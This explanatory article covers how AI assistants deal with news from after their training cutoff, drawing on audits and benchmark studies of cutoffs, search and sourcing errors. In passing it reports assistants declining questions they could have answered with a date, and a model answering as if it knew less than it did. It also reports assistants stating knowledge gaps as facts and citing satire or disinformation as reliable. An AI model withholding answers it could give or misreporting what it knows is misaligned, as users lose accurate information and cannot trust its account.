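# How AI assistants should handle news from after their training cutoff

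## What a training cutoff is and how assistants answer questions about news

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a program that a developer trains on a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. The developer has to stop collecting text at some point, and the training cutoff is the date after which the model has little or no training text. An assistant can answer questions about later events only if the model gets newer text another way, usually through a web search.

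Memory is what a model can state from training alone. Researchers call it parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Retrieval means searching the web or an index and adding the results to the text the model reads before it answers. A question about this morning's news needs retrieval, but the answer nearly always draws on memory as well, and the reader usually cannot tell which parts came from which source.

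### How many people ask assistants for news

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026, reports that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among the youngest respondents, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford.

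The most common use among these people is asking a follow-up question (42%), ahead of getting the latest news (35%) and summaries (34%). A third ask the chatbot to judge whether a source is reliable. Many questions therefore probably come from users who have already heard part of the story. The Reuters Institute notes that Google switches off AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, for certain queries about breaking news and shows links to original reporting instead.

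Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original report. That is roughly four in nine of those users, and the figure is self-reported. The others mostly see only the assistant's wording.

Two studies supply much of the evidence on how good that wording is. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is an audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 answers from four assistants. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is a Stanford-led study that put 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots in February 2026.

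### Why memory stops, and how old it gets

Training sets a model's parameters, and ordinary use does not change them. What a user types or a search returns becomes part of the text of that one conversation. Some assistants have a "memory" feature that keeps notes on past chats, but software inserts those notes as text too, and the model itself stays the same. Developers also have a commercial reason to keep a released model fixed. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* offers "snapshots", fixed versions that let a business rely on the same behaviour from one month to the next. To update the model's built-in knowledge, the developer has to train it further and release the result as a new version.

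Preparing a model for release takes months. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes the usual sequence: pretraining on large datasets, which gives a model its general abilities, then "substantial post-training" to make it a useful and well-behaved assistant, with safety evaluations before release. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, and the AWS page *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September as its launch date, over four months later. Claude Fable 5 had a similar delay. Its training data ran to January 2026, according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, and it was released on 9 June, according to a notice reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Google's Gemini 3 models have a cutoff of January 2025, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates from November of that year, about ten months later.

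The gap between a model's training cutoff and the present is smallest at release and grows from then on. When Suzgun and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026, its training cutoff was just over a year old. Amazon has committed to keeping GPT-6 Astra available until at least September 2027, when its cutoff will be more than sixteen months old.

A model's knowledge can become less reliable months before its training cutoff. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the training data cutoff marks the full range of the data, while the "reliable knowledge cutoff" marks the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six systems in the Stanford-led test, had a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The gap can be larger for Google's models.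 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives that model's cutoff as March 2026 but says users may find that its knowledge stops at January 2025 in some domains. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates that document to 2 September 2026, so parts of the model's knowledge were more than a year and a half old from the start.

One likely reason for the blur is that people keep writing about an event for years. Training data that ends in July contains a lot about the previous summer and little about June. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes the result as knowledge that is solid on well-covered topics and thin on anything "rare, recent, or niche".

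A model can get an event wrong even if it happened before the training cutoff, because the training data can contain much more text from before the event. Willison reports that Anthropic's instructions to its Claude 4.6 models included a sentence stating that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Without that sentence, the models would deny that he was president. Willison attributes this to the cutoff date combined with what the models had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. But Anthropic lists the training data for these models as running to August 2025, about seven months after the inauguration.

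### The path of one question

Suzgun and colleagues based one of their questions on BBC coverage from 9 February 2026, asking which city hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. An assistant with web search answers a question like this in several stages, and what it learned in training can influence each stage.

First, before the model reads the question, the assistant's software gives it a system prompt, a block of text from the developer. This text contains standing instructions and, as Anthropic's *System prompts* explains, up-to-date information such as the current date. A model has no clock, so if the date is missing, it can infer the year only from its training text, and its answer about "the latest round" of talks may describe the latest round in that text. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to Claude's programming interface, so developers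 who use it have to supply the date themselves. Suzgun and colleagues wrote the date into their questions ("Today is February 10, 2026").

The prompt can also state the model's training cutoff. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page containing a system prompt in English, gives the end of June 2026 as the reliable cutoff. It instructs the model to answer as a highly informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the present date. If a user asks who holds an office, the model should give the most recent name it has, note that this may be outdated, and suggest web search. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it cannot check.

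These rules describe an assistant working from memory because Anthropic publishes only a version used in some chats with web search turned off, according to its index of prompts. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the published text, and the model listed further blocks of instructions, including guidelines for web search and citation. If the model's account is right, outsiders cannot read the rules that matter most for news.

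Developers occasionally put news directly into the system prompt. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events fell after Claude Opus 5's training cutoff, so Anthropic added a short account of them to that model's system prompt, with an instruction to look for newer information where search is available. This method works for a handful of foreseeable questions but could not cover a day's news.

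The next step is deciding whether to search. In the search tools that Anthropic and Google offer to developers, the model makes this decision itself. According to Google's documentation, the model analyses the prompt and determines whether a search can improve the answer. This is difficult because the model has to rely mostly on its memory to judge whether that memory is out of date. Talks between Russia and Ukraine also took place in 2022, some of them in Istanbul. A model trained on plenty of text about those talks may answer with that plausible city without searching.

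If the model searches, it has to write a query. In Anthropic's example for developers, the model produces a structured request that contains the name of the search tool and the words to look for. Software then runs the search and adds the results to the text the model is reading. A model can issue several queries for one question. Google's sample for a question about the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament has two queries with slightly different wording. The words of a query come partly from the user and partly from the model's memory. If the model adds "Istanbul" because the earlier talks were there, the search will tend to favour pages about Istanbul, and the results will seem to confirm the guess.

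The search returns a ranked list. Each result in Anthropic's example has a web address, a title and a "page age", along with content from the page. Search tools often return only a snippet, a short extract that may lack the date or surrounding context. Any date that is included needs care because it applies to the page, not the event. Anthropic's example gives a page age of April 30, 2025 for a Wikipedia article about the mathematician Claude Shannon, who was born in 1916. The same confusion is much harder to spot in a story that changes from week to week, because a page with a recent date may be describing the first round of talks.

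In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the results and passes on only what appears relevant. This removes a lot of useless text, but it also creates another way for the model's training data to affect the answer. A filter that looks for names from that data could discard the one report with different names.

The model then writes its answer, drawing on its parameters and a single stretch of text that contains the system prompt, the question and the snippets. Suppose the best snippet gives the host city but not the names of the people who led the two delegations. The model can omit the names, search again, or supply them from memory. Names supplied from memory will read as smoothly as the city does, even if one of the negotiators has since lost the job.

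How sure an answer sounds is separate from whether it is right. An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If it marks a hundred answers "90% sure", it is well calibrated if ninety are correct and overconfident if only sixty are. News answers rarely contain percentages, but phrases like "officials have confirmed" and "early reports suggest" also express degrees of confidence.

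Sometimes an assistant should abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not yet known. An assistant without web search should say that it does not know who won yesterday's election, but one that has searched while officials are still counting should say that nobody knows yet. Testers have to score abstention separately from error, because a count of right answers alone can hide an increase in wrong ones. In one test, Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and marked each answer as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 5, but also slightly more wrong ones.

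The last step is adding links. Google's system returns a list of sources and a table that matches parts of the answer to those sources. In the sample answer to the Euro 2024 question, roughly the first 85 characters, which name Spain as the winner, are linked to an Al Jazeera page, and the next sentence is linked to both Al Jazeera and UEFA, European football's governing body. A link can appear to support a whole sentence even when half of it came from the page and the other half from memory. This makes statements from memory harder to spot, since ideally they would stand out by having no link.

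An assistant may also provide a sound link but misattribute the material, crediting a claim or quotation to an outlet or person that did not make it. Suzgun and colleagues give an example from February 2026. A BBC article reported that the White House had begun or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, citing the Center for Progressive Reform. Many older texts mention the plan alongside the Heritage Foundation, the think tank behind it. An assistant that attributes the 53% to Heritage gets the number right but presents a count by one of the plan's critics as a statement by its sponsor.

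## Recognising that a question needs a search

An assistant can safely answer from memory only if the information is still true. To judge that, it needs today's date and a rough idea of when its knowledge of the subject ends, and without help it often gets both wrong.

### Why a model may not know what year it is

A model's training text comes from many different years, and most pages describe the year they were written as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses two tasks to find which year a model takes to be the current one. The first gives the model the opening words "In 1960 there", with a different year each time, and compares the probability of a past-tense verb next ("was", "were") with that of a present or future one ("is", "are", "will"). The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the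 current year implied by the model's grammar. The second task asks for the current year in ten wordings and averages the answers.

Across 13 models fresh from pretraining, the verb test's estimates were an average of 0.85 years from the end of the training data. The direct question worked much worse at that stage. The one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, an open model, had training data running to December 2023, but its answers averaged 2011, with a spread of 15 years between wordings. After fine-tuning on example conversations, its answer was 2023 every time. The fine-tuning data largely determines this answer. When the researchers added 200 to every year in that data, the answer became 2223. Unless a model like this is told otherwise, its answer will remain 2023 for as long as people use it.

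Putting the date in the system prompt, the obvious remedy, only partly works. The team tested this with 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. A version of the small OLMo model trained on such prompts output the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses shifted to match in only 1.7% of cases. Results for other models varied widely. The largest Gemma 3 model output the requested year for 30% of the targets, while the largest Qwen 3.5 model did so for all of them. The Qwen model's tenses matched in 53% of cases, the best result of any model.

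Most of those target years are far from the present, and no model in the comparison had more than 27 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to a commercial assistant that reads today's date. But the two notions of the year seem to be separate inside a model. Editing the model's parameters could change either one, but no edit changed both. An assistant could therefore state today's date correctly and still write about last month's election as if it hadn't happened yet.

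### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Asking a model for its own cutoff works no better. People wrote the training text before the model existed, so the answer has to come from fine-tuning, the system prompt or pages about older models. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open model OpenAI released in August 2025, gave its cutoff as September 2021, while OpenAI gives July 2024. September 2021 is also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, so gpt-oss-120b may have picked up the date from text about that model.

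A team at the University of Lodz in Poland built LLMLagBench to measure models' training cutoffs from the outside. They collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped each day's items by topic, and used a language model to draft about 8,400 questions. They checked every question by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict before the news came out. For example, a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 qualified, but one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 did not, because the festival is always on 5 May.

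Each model answers all 1,713 questions, about seven for every week of news, with an instruction to write "I don't know" if it does not know. A second model marks each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the reference answer. In date order, these marks should drop suddenly where the training data stops. An algorithm called PELT looks for such drops by cutting the series into segments. In its usual form for this kind of task, it chooses the cuts that minimise

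*(sum of squared distances between each mark and its segment's average) + (penalty × number of cuts).*

Extra cuts always improve the fit, and the penalty keeps the algorithm from cutting at every small wobble.

| Model | Cutoff the model gives | Cutoff the developer gives | Measured drops | "Don't know" or evasive after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | late 2023 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | 77% |
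| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Apr 2024 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Nov 2023 | Aug 2024 | Jan 2024 | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Sep 2021 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | 32% |

Grok 4's average mark stayed at about 1.7 until late 2024, then fell steeply within weeks. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell in two stages, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that early drops like the first one may mark the end of an initial training phase, with patchier data added later.

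A drop may not mark the end of a training phase. Models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all show a drop in February 2023, and it seems unlikely that nine companies ended a training phase in the same month. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web text that they all use, would explain the coincidence more simply. Each model's last drop is better evidence, because it varies between models and often falls close to the developer's cutoff date.

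### Why stated and actual cutoffs differ

For gpt-oss-120b the measured drop comes ten months before the official cutoff. Thin coverage of the final months can produce a gap like that.

A model may also know a little about events after its published cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish a cutoff to warn users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. The date may cover only the pretraining data, while the human feedback that developers collect afterwards adds some newer information.

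Training can also teach a model to answer as if it had learned less than it has. Paleka and colleagues asked an August 2024 version of GPT-4o when in 2023 Joe Biden met Xi Jinping. The model replied that "there is no public record of a specific meeting". When they added a system prompt that put its cutoff at November 2023, a month later than the official one, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit, but it gave the date only after the stated cutoff was changed.

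A model that knows too much spoils the result of a forecasting test. For news, it is more harmful when a model knows less than its stated cutoff implies, because it will answer from memory about months its training data barely covers.

### What system prompts say about dates and searching

A model cannot reliably work out its training cutoff or the current date, so developers write both into the system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page that gives the prompt in English, lists the end of May 2026 as the reliable cutoff in its version of 9 November. Software fills in the current date near the end of the prompt, as in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. Willison notes that this placement makes sense for caching, where a server reuses its earlier processing of the unchanged part of a prompt.

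The Opus 5 prompt has the same rules on office-holders and later events as Fable 5.1's. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German version of that model's page, has one more rule that matters for news: Claude should say when it cannot verify a name or figure, and say that it doesn't know when it has no real basis for one.

In Opus 5's prompt, Anthropic also explicitly tells Claude to search when someone asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child, a subject far from the news. If web search is available, Claude should find the product's label and confirm the dose against an official copy. If it cannot search or find the label, it should not give any number from memory. Anthropic's reason is that a small error could harm an infant or toddler.

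xAI took a different line with Grok. Its published prompt of November 2025, as Suzgun and colleagues quote it, includes the sentence "Your knowledge is continuously updated - no strict knowledge cutoff." That can be true only of the whole product with its search tools. The Grok 4 model has a cutoff like any other, in November 2024, and a model that took the sentence literally would have no reason to doubt its memory. The same prompt also encourages wide searches of the social network X for fast-moving events, which may offset the risk. Suzgun and colleagues decline to attribute any difference in accuracy to these prompts, because the models differ in too many other ways.

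OpenAI and Google released no system prompts for the products in that study, and Anthropic does not publish the prompts it uses when search is turned on. Outsiders therefore cannot read any general rules these assistants may have for deciding whether to search for news.

### How much a search adds

The best measure of how much searching helps comes from the Stanford-led test. Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected the top fifteen articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash turned each service's articles into 25 multiple-choice questions in that service's language, on details such as a figure, a place or the source of a quotation. Six chatbots, each with its developer's own web search switched on, answered all 2,100 questions in parallel, giving 12,600 answers.

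Each question had five options. The wrong options were plausible and close to the correct answer, such as a similar number or the correct quotation attributed to the wrong person. The position of the correct option rotated between questions. Software read the chosen letter from each reply, and a reply with no readable letter after three retries counted as wrong.

| System | Stated cutoff | All six services | US & Canada | Hindi |
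|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Jan 2025 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | 95.0% | 96.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Jan 2025 | 93.7% | 96.0% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Jan 2025 | 90.4% | 95.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | Sep 2024 | 85.0% | 88.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct 2023 | 69.0% | 74.3% | 54.6% |

These are high scores for events that the BBC had reported only hours earlier, though the systems score lower when they have to answer in their own words. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 means little, because Gemini 3 Flash also wrote the questions. Every system did worst in Hindi, and most errors overall came from searches that found nothing useful or found a different report. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released newer models since.

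The team then put the US & Canada questions to the same systems with web search switched off. Excluding the much weaker GPT-4o mini, scores fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. Grok 4's score fell the most, with its errors rising from 0.8 to 12.2 a day out of 25 questions.

A score of 51–61% without any access to the news looks surprisingly good, but guessing accounts for part of it. With five options, a model that knows nothing will still get 20% right. If it knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest, its expected score *s* is

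*s = k + (1 − k)/5, so k = (s − 0.2)/0.8.*

By this formula, a score of 51% corresponds to knowing 39% of the answers, and 61% to knowing 51%. The same correction barely changes the scores with search, which become 86–96%. If the model can rule out two of the five options on general grounds, it guesses among three, and the share it knows without search drops to about 25–40%.

A model can also answer some questions with an informed guess. One question was why NASA had cut short a rehearsal for the Artemis II moon mission in early February, and the answer was a hydrogen leak. Hydrogen leaks had also delayed Artemis I in 2022, so a model could pick that option without any information about the rehearsal. Other questions come from new stories but concern older facts. A report on a murder-for-hire case led to a question about which government department houses India's foreign intelligence service,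 and a model can answer that from its training data.

This comparison shows how much searching helps. It is weaker evidence of whether a model recognises that it needs to search, because the format forced an answer and every question opened with a recent date. With search on, the systems cited at least one web page in 85–98% of their answers, so they evidently searched most of the time. An ordinary user who leaves out the date gives the model a much weaker hint that it needs to search.

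### A rule for when to search

The chance that a remembered fact is out of date depends on how often facts of that kind change and how long ago the model's knowledge ends. If changes come at random at an average rate of *λ* per year, the chance of at least one change in *t* years is

*p = 1 − e^(−λt).*

Suppose a ministry gets a new minister every four years on average, so *λ* is 0.25. One year after the cutoff, the chance that the minister named in the model's training data has left is 22%. If the model's coverage of that country ended a year before the stated cutoff, *t* is two years and the chance rises to 39%.

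A death toll changes much faster. If officials revise an earthquake's toll twice a day, a six-hour-old figure has a 39% chance of being out of date, and a day-old figure has an 86% chance. The model has no figure for an earthquake after its cutoff, but the rate still matters in a long conversation, because a toll that the assistant looked up in the morning needs another search in the afternoon.

A person's birthplace never changes, so *λ* is zero however old the model is. The model may still have learned it wrongly, which is unlikely for a famous politician but quite likely for a village councillor. *p* should therefore be the chance that the remembered answer is wrong for any reason.

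Known dates should override the formula. Ministers often change after elections, and a model's training data may show that an election was due between the cutoff and today. The question can also give clues. "Is she still the minister?" suggests that the user has heard something, and a name the model does not recognise may be newer than its training data. Suzgun and colleagues list several datasets that already sort questions by how often their answers change: FreshQA, which includes a category for fast-changing knowledge; CDQA, which covers Chinese news; and EverGreenQA, which separates stable answers from changeable ones in several languages.

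The hardest cases are questions that do not sound like news. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 about factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood. The EU had made exactly that level its legal limit in February 2024, after the measured end of the model's training data, but nothing in the question indicated that the rules had recently changed. The model relied on older, looser American standards and expressed no doubt about whether they were current.

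Whether to search also depends on what each kind of mistake costs. A needless search costs a few seconds and some computing, and it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one from a bad page. A missed search gives the user an outdated answer that looks just like a good one. Let *L* be the harm of a wrong answer, *c* the cost of a search, *r* the chance that a search corrects a wrong memory, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. Searching pays when

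*p × r × L > (1 − p) × h × L + c.*

If *r* is 90%, *h* is 3% and *c* is a hundredth of *L*, the assistant should search whenever *p* is above about 4%. These numbers are again only illustrative. For a famous politician's birthplace, *p* is below that threshold. For the minister, *p* passes it about nine weeks after the cutoff, which is before most models are released. On these assumptions, an assistant should look up current office-holders from the day it is released.

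As the stakes rise, the effort of searching becomes negligible and the threshold for searching falls to about 3%. The risk of a bad page, *h*, keeps it from falling further. For a high-stakes question, choosing the source is therefore as important as deciding to search. Anthropic's rule on children's medicines fits this, since it requires both a search and an official copy of the label.

### What a good answer looks like without a search tool

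Sometimes the assistant cannot search, because the user has switched the tool off or a developer built an application without one. It should then use the same estimate of *p* to decide how to word its answer. For the birthplace, a plain answer is enough, and Anthropic tells Claude to mention its cutoff only when it is relevant. For the minister, a good answer gives the last name the model has, the month that information dates from, and any particular reason to expect a change: "As of May 2026 it was X, but an election was due in September, so check." For last week's earthquake, the assistant should give no death toll, explain that its information ends before the earthquake, and suggest a live source such as the country's civil protection agency.

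The most misleading failure is to present a gap in the model's information as a fact about the world. GPT-4o did this when it said there was no public record of a meeting that had taken place nine months before that version of the model was released. In a similar example from Pęzik and colleagues, a model says that the boxer George Foreman is still alive as of 2025, though he died on 21 March of that year. An accurate answer would say that the model has no report of his death up to a certain month.

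Models also differ in how readily they decline to answer. Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% of the LLMLagBench questions about events after its measured cutoff and averaged 0.14 marks out of 2, so nearly all of its attempts were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of the questions about events between February 2023 and December 2024, a period its training data partly covered. Some of those refusals were surely right, but a model that declines too readily withholds facts it could have given with a date.

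An assistant can still be useful when a user mentions an event from after its cutoff. If someone says that a president resigned yesterday and asks what happens next, the assistant can say that it can't check the resignation and then explain the constitutional process that follows when a president resigns.

If the prompt doesn't include a date, the model also has to estimate *t*. Models are usually released some time after their training data ends and then used for a long time, so the model's estimate will usually be more accurate if it assumes that at least a year has passed since its training data ended.

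## Finding the right report and checking its date and quality

An assistant that searches can still retrieve the wrong page. With fresh news, this happens far more often than misreading the right page, so most errors occur before the model starts writing.

### Where the errors arise

The six chatbots in the Stanford-led test gave 1,497 wrong answers out of 12,600. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI judges sort each error into one of eight classes using the same instructions, and used the majority verdict.

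| Class | Errors | Share | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 581 | 38.8% | The search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 490 | 32.7% | The model answered from a report on the same subject that had different details |
| Answer formatting | 137 | 9.2% | The model had the right information but its reply was malformed |
| Inference override | 123 | 8.2% | The model put its own reasoning or memory above what it had found |
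| Entity misbinding | 67 | 4.5% | The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 49 | 3.3% | The model found the right report and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 27 | 1.8% | The model confused two periods or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 23 | 1.5% | The model lost a word that changes the meaning, such as "proposed" |

Retrieval failure and source divergence make up 71.5% of the errors. The true share is probably higher, because formatting errors are largely a product of the test, and excluding them raises the share to 79%. In one formatting error, GPT-5 correctly explained that India's foreign intelligence service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, then marked the option for the foreign ministry. A person reading that reply could have picked out the right fact. Only about four in every thousand answers were wrong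 because the model misread the right report.

All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors, and two of the three agreed on another 36.1%. In the remaining 141 cases, each judge chose a different class, and a fixed order of priority determined which one was used. Even if that rule had wrongly put all 141 into the two largest classes, those classes would still account for 62% of the errors. A more serious weakness is that the team had not yet compared the judges' verdicts with human ones, and it describes the counts as approximate.

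The classes also do not separate the search engine's faults from the model's. The model writes the query and chooses which results to rely on, so a better model could reduce retrieval failures with the same search engine.

Retrieval failures were most common on very local questions, such as an incident in a village, a detail of local administration or a remark by someone English-language media rarely cover. Retrieval failures made up almost half of the errors in Russian, where the chatbots often found a different story about the same person or topic.

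A failed search does the most damage when the assistant treats it as evidence. In the EBU and BBC audit, Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use the broadcaster's site, 1tv.ge, where possible. Perplexity found nothing about it there and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not given one. It also told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that RTP had no information on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles on the subject. In both cases, Perplexity could accurately have said that it found no report.

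### Right subject, wrong report

In the Stanford-led test on 9 February 2026, researchers asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%. English-language maritime reports gave figures of 10–12%, but these had a different scope and came from a different time. GPT-5 answered 10%, citing a single website, sagarsandesh.in.

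GPT-5 took that number from a report similar to the one it needed, and there is no sign that it misread the report. Source divergence like this is hard to catch because a user who follows the link will find a page that supports the answer, and only someone who has the right report will notice the error.

It is less clear whether ten percent is false. The test counted 7% as correct because the question came from the BBC article, but the question didn't mention the article or define "working". Suzgun and colleagues accept any source that supports the expected figure, and they do not claim that the model should have found the BBC's page in particular. Ten percent is the wrong answer for a user who wants to check a story they have just read, but it might serve a user who is curious about Indian sailors just as well as 7%.

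In a few cases the expected answer looks doubtful. The BBC reported an audience of 125 million for Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show. Gemini 3 Pro found an average of 124.9 million for the whole game and two figures for the show, 128.2 million and 135 million. It answered 135 million, which it attributed to CBS News and other outlets. The test marked this wrong, but the BBC's figure may have been the audience for the game. Some of the 1,497 errors are therefore disagreements between sources, and the classification does not show how many.

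The same problem occurs within one language when a report covers too much or too little. The team found answers that gave crude oil imports when the question was about all imports, and the number of men playing cricket when it was about both men and women. Asked how much the US had raised from tariffs the previous year, Gemini 3 Pro answered $320 billion, while the BBC had reported $240 billion. One of Gemini's sources gave $320 billion as an annualised figure, which is what a full year at the current pace would bring in. Its sources also included estimates of $240 billion, $264 billion and $287 billion.

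When a user asks what someone said and the search misses the article that reports it, the model may answer from general knowledge of the subject. For example, it may attribute to a minister a sensible statement about the economy that the minister never made.

### Why the chatbots did worse in Hindi

The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% for each of the other five BBC services. GPT-4o mini's low scores do not explain the gap, because the other five chatbots together made 19.6 errors a day in Hindi and between 6.6 and 9.6 in each of the other services.

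Suzgun and colleagues rule out poor comprehension, since the models write fluent Hindi and reason competently in it. Their test without web search supports this, because GPT-5 did worse in Hindi than in English only when it had to search for information. With search off, it scored about 60% in Hindi and about 58% in English. Search added 31 points in English but only 15 in Hindi.

The citations suggest that it often found English-language sources instead. English Wikipedia was the most cited site in answers to Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. The most cited India-focused outlets were Hindustan Times (2.5%), Aaj Tak (2.2%) and India Today (2.1%), and only Aaj Tak publishes mainly in Hindi. Chatbots from all four companies also made similar wrong substitutions, so the errors probably have a common cause.

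These percentages are small, though, and Wikipedia is a single site while Hindi journalism is spread over many. Reliance on English sources was at least as strong in Russian, where English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together received 5.4% of citations and the leading Russian outlet, RBC, received 2.2%. Yet accuracy in Russian was about 90%, so reliance on English sources cannot by itself explain the Hindi gap. It reduces accuracy when the English reports lack details found in local ones, which is probably more common for a road accident in Kanpur than for the war in Ukraine. The team also suggests that search engines may index pages in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly, and may be worse at matching Indian names that have several spellings.

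Two features of the test probably exaggerate the gap. First, BBC Hindi runs more stories about local affairs, transport and education, topics on which the chatbots do worse in every language. This explains only part of the gap, because the chatbots also did worse in Hindi when the team compared only education stories. Second, the team sent every question from servers in the United States. Search engines adjust their results to the user's location, so someone in India might have received more Hindi pages for the same question. Repeating the test from India would be the simplest way to find out how much this matters, but nobody has done so yet.

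The researchers leave open why models turn to English sources. Most coverage of some events may be in English, the models' training data may favour English, search engines may rank English pages higher, or the models may phrase their queries in ways that bring up English pages. An assistant can address the last possible cause itself by phrasing its queries differently.

### Old pages and unsuitable ones

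A page can be on the right subject and still be far too old. When the BBC asked "Should I be worried about the bird flu", Microsoft's Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. For the Italian broadcaster Rai, Copilot explained what NATO does with the help of an article from 2014 and a video from 2022 about NATO's first meeting after Russia invaded Ukraine. When RTP asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025, a month before the question.

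All these cases come from the EBU and BBC audit, in which journalists questioned the free versions of the assistants in May and June 2025. They asked each assistant to use reporting from the journalists' own organisations where possible. That instruction may have made the assistants more likely to use old pages, because an assistant looking for a BBC page on bird flu vaccines has fewer recent ones to choose from. Even so, an assistant should not present a trial from 2006 as current.

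Other sources were unsuitable regardless of their date. When Radio France asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini based its answer on a satirical radio segment and repeated a lewd joke from it without saying that the programme was comedy. Perplexity used a satirical column to explain to Radio France why people dislike Tesla. Gemini cited an eBay listing in an answer to the US broadcaster NPR about China's exports. When Czech public radio asked why Volodymyr Zelensky does not wear suits, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited prvnizpravy.cz, a Czech site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as a source of Russian disinformation. Some internet providers blocked the site at the start of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

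A person who opens these pages sees warning signs, such as the name of a comedy show or a "buy" button, but a snippet often omits them. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that assistants "treat all sources as equally reliable" and present blogs or social media posts next to established news organisations without distinguishing them.

A source's quality also depends on the claim it is used to support. The Kremlin's website is a good source for what the Russian government says, but it was a poor choice when the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president. Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's evaluator noted that these sites omit the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to serve for so long. An answer based on such sources can get every date right without telling the reader how he stayed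 in office. Company websites cause a milder version of this problem. Half of Gemini's sources on what Nvidia is famous for came from Nvidia, and the German broadcaster DW thought the answer read like a press release.

Wikipedia is harder to judge. It made up 58% of the 108 sources that ChatGPT cited in its answers to Radio-Canada, Canada's French-language public broadcaster. It is often a good guide to a story's background and to the names worth searching for. For the latest figure, an assistant is better off opening the news report that the Wikipedia article cites, because the article may lag behind the report or summarise it loosely.

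### Sanctioned Russian outlets

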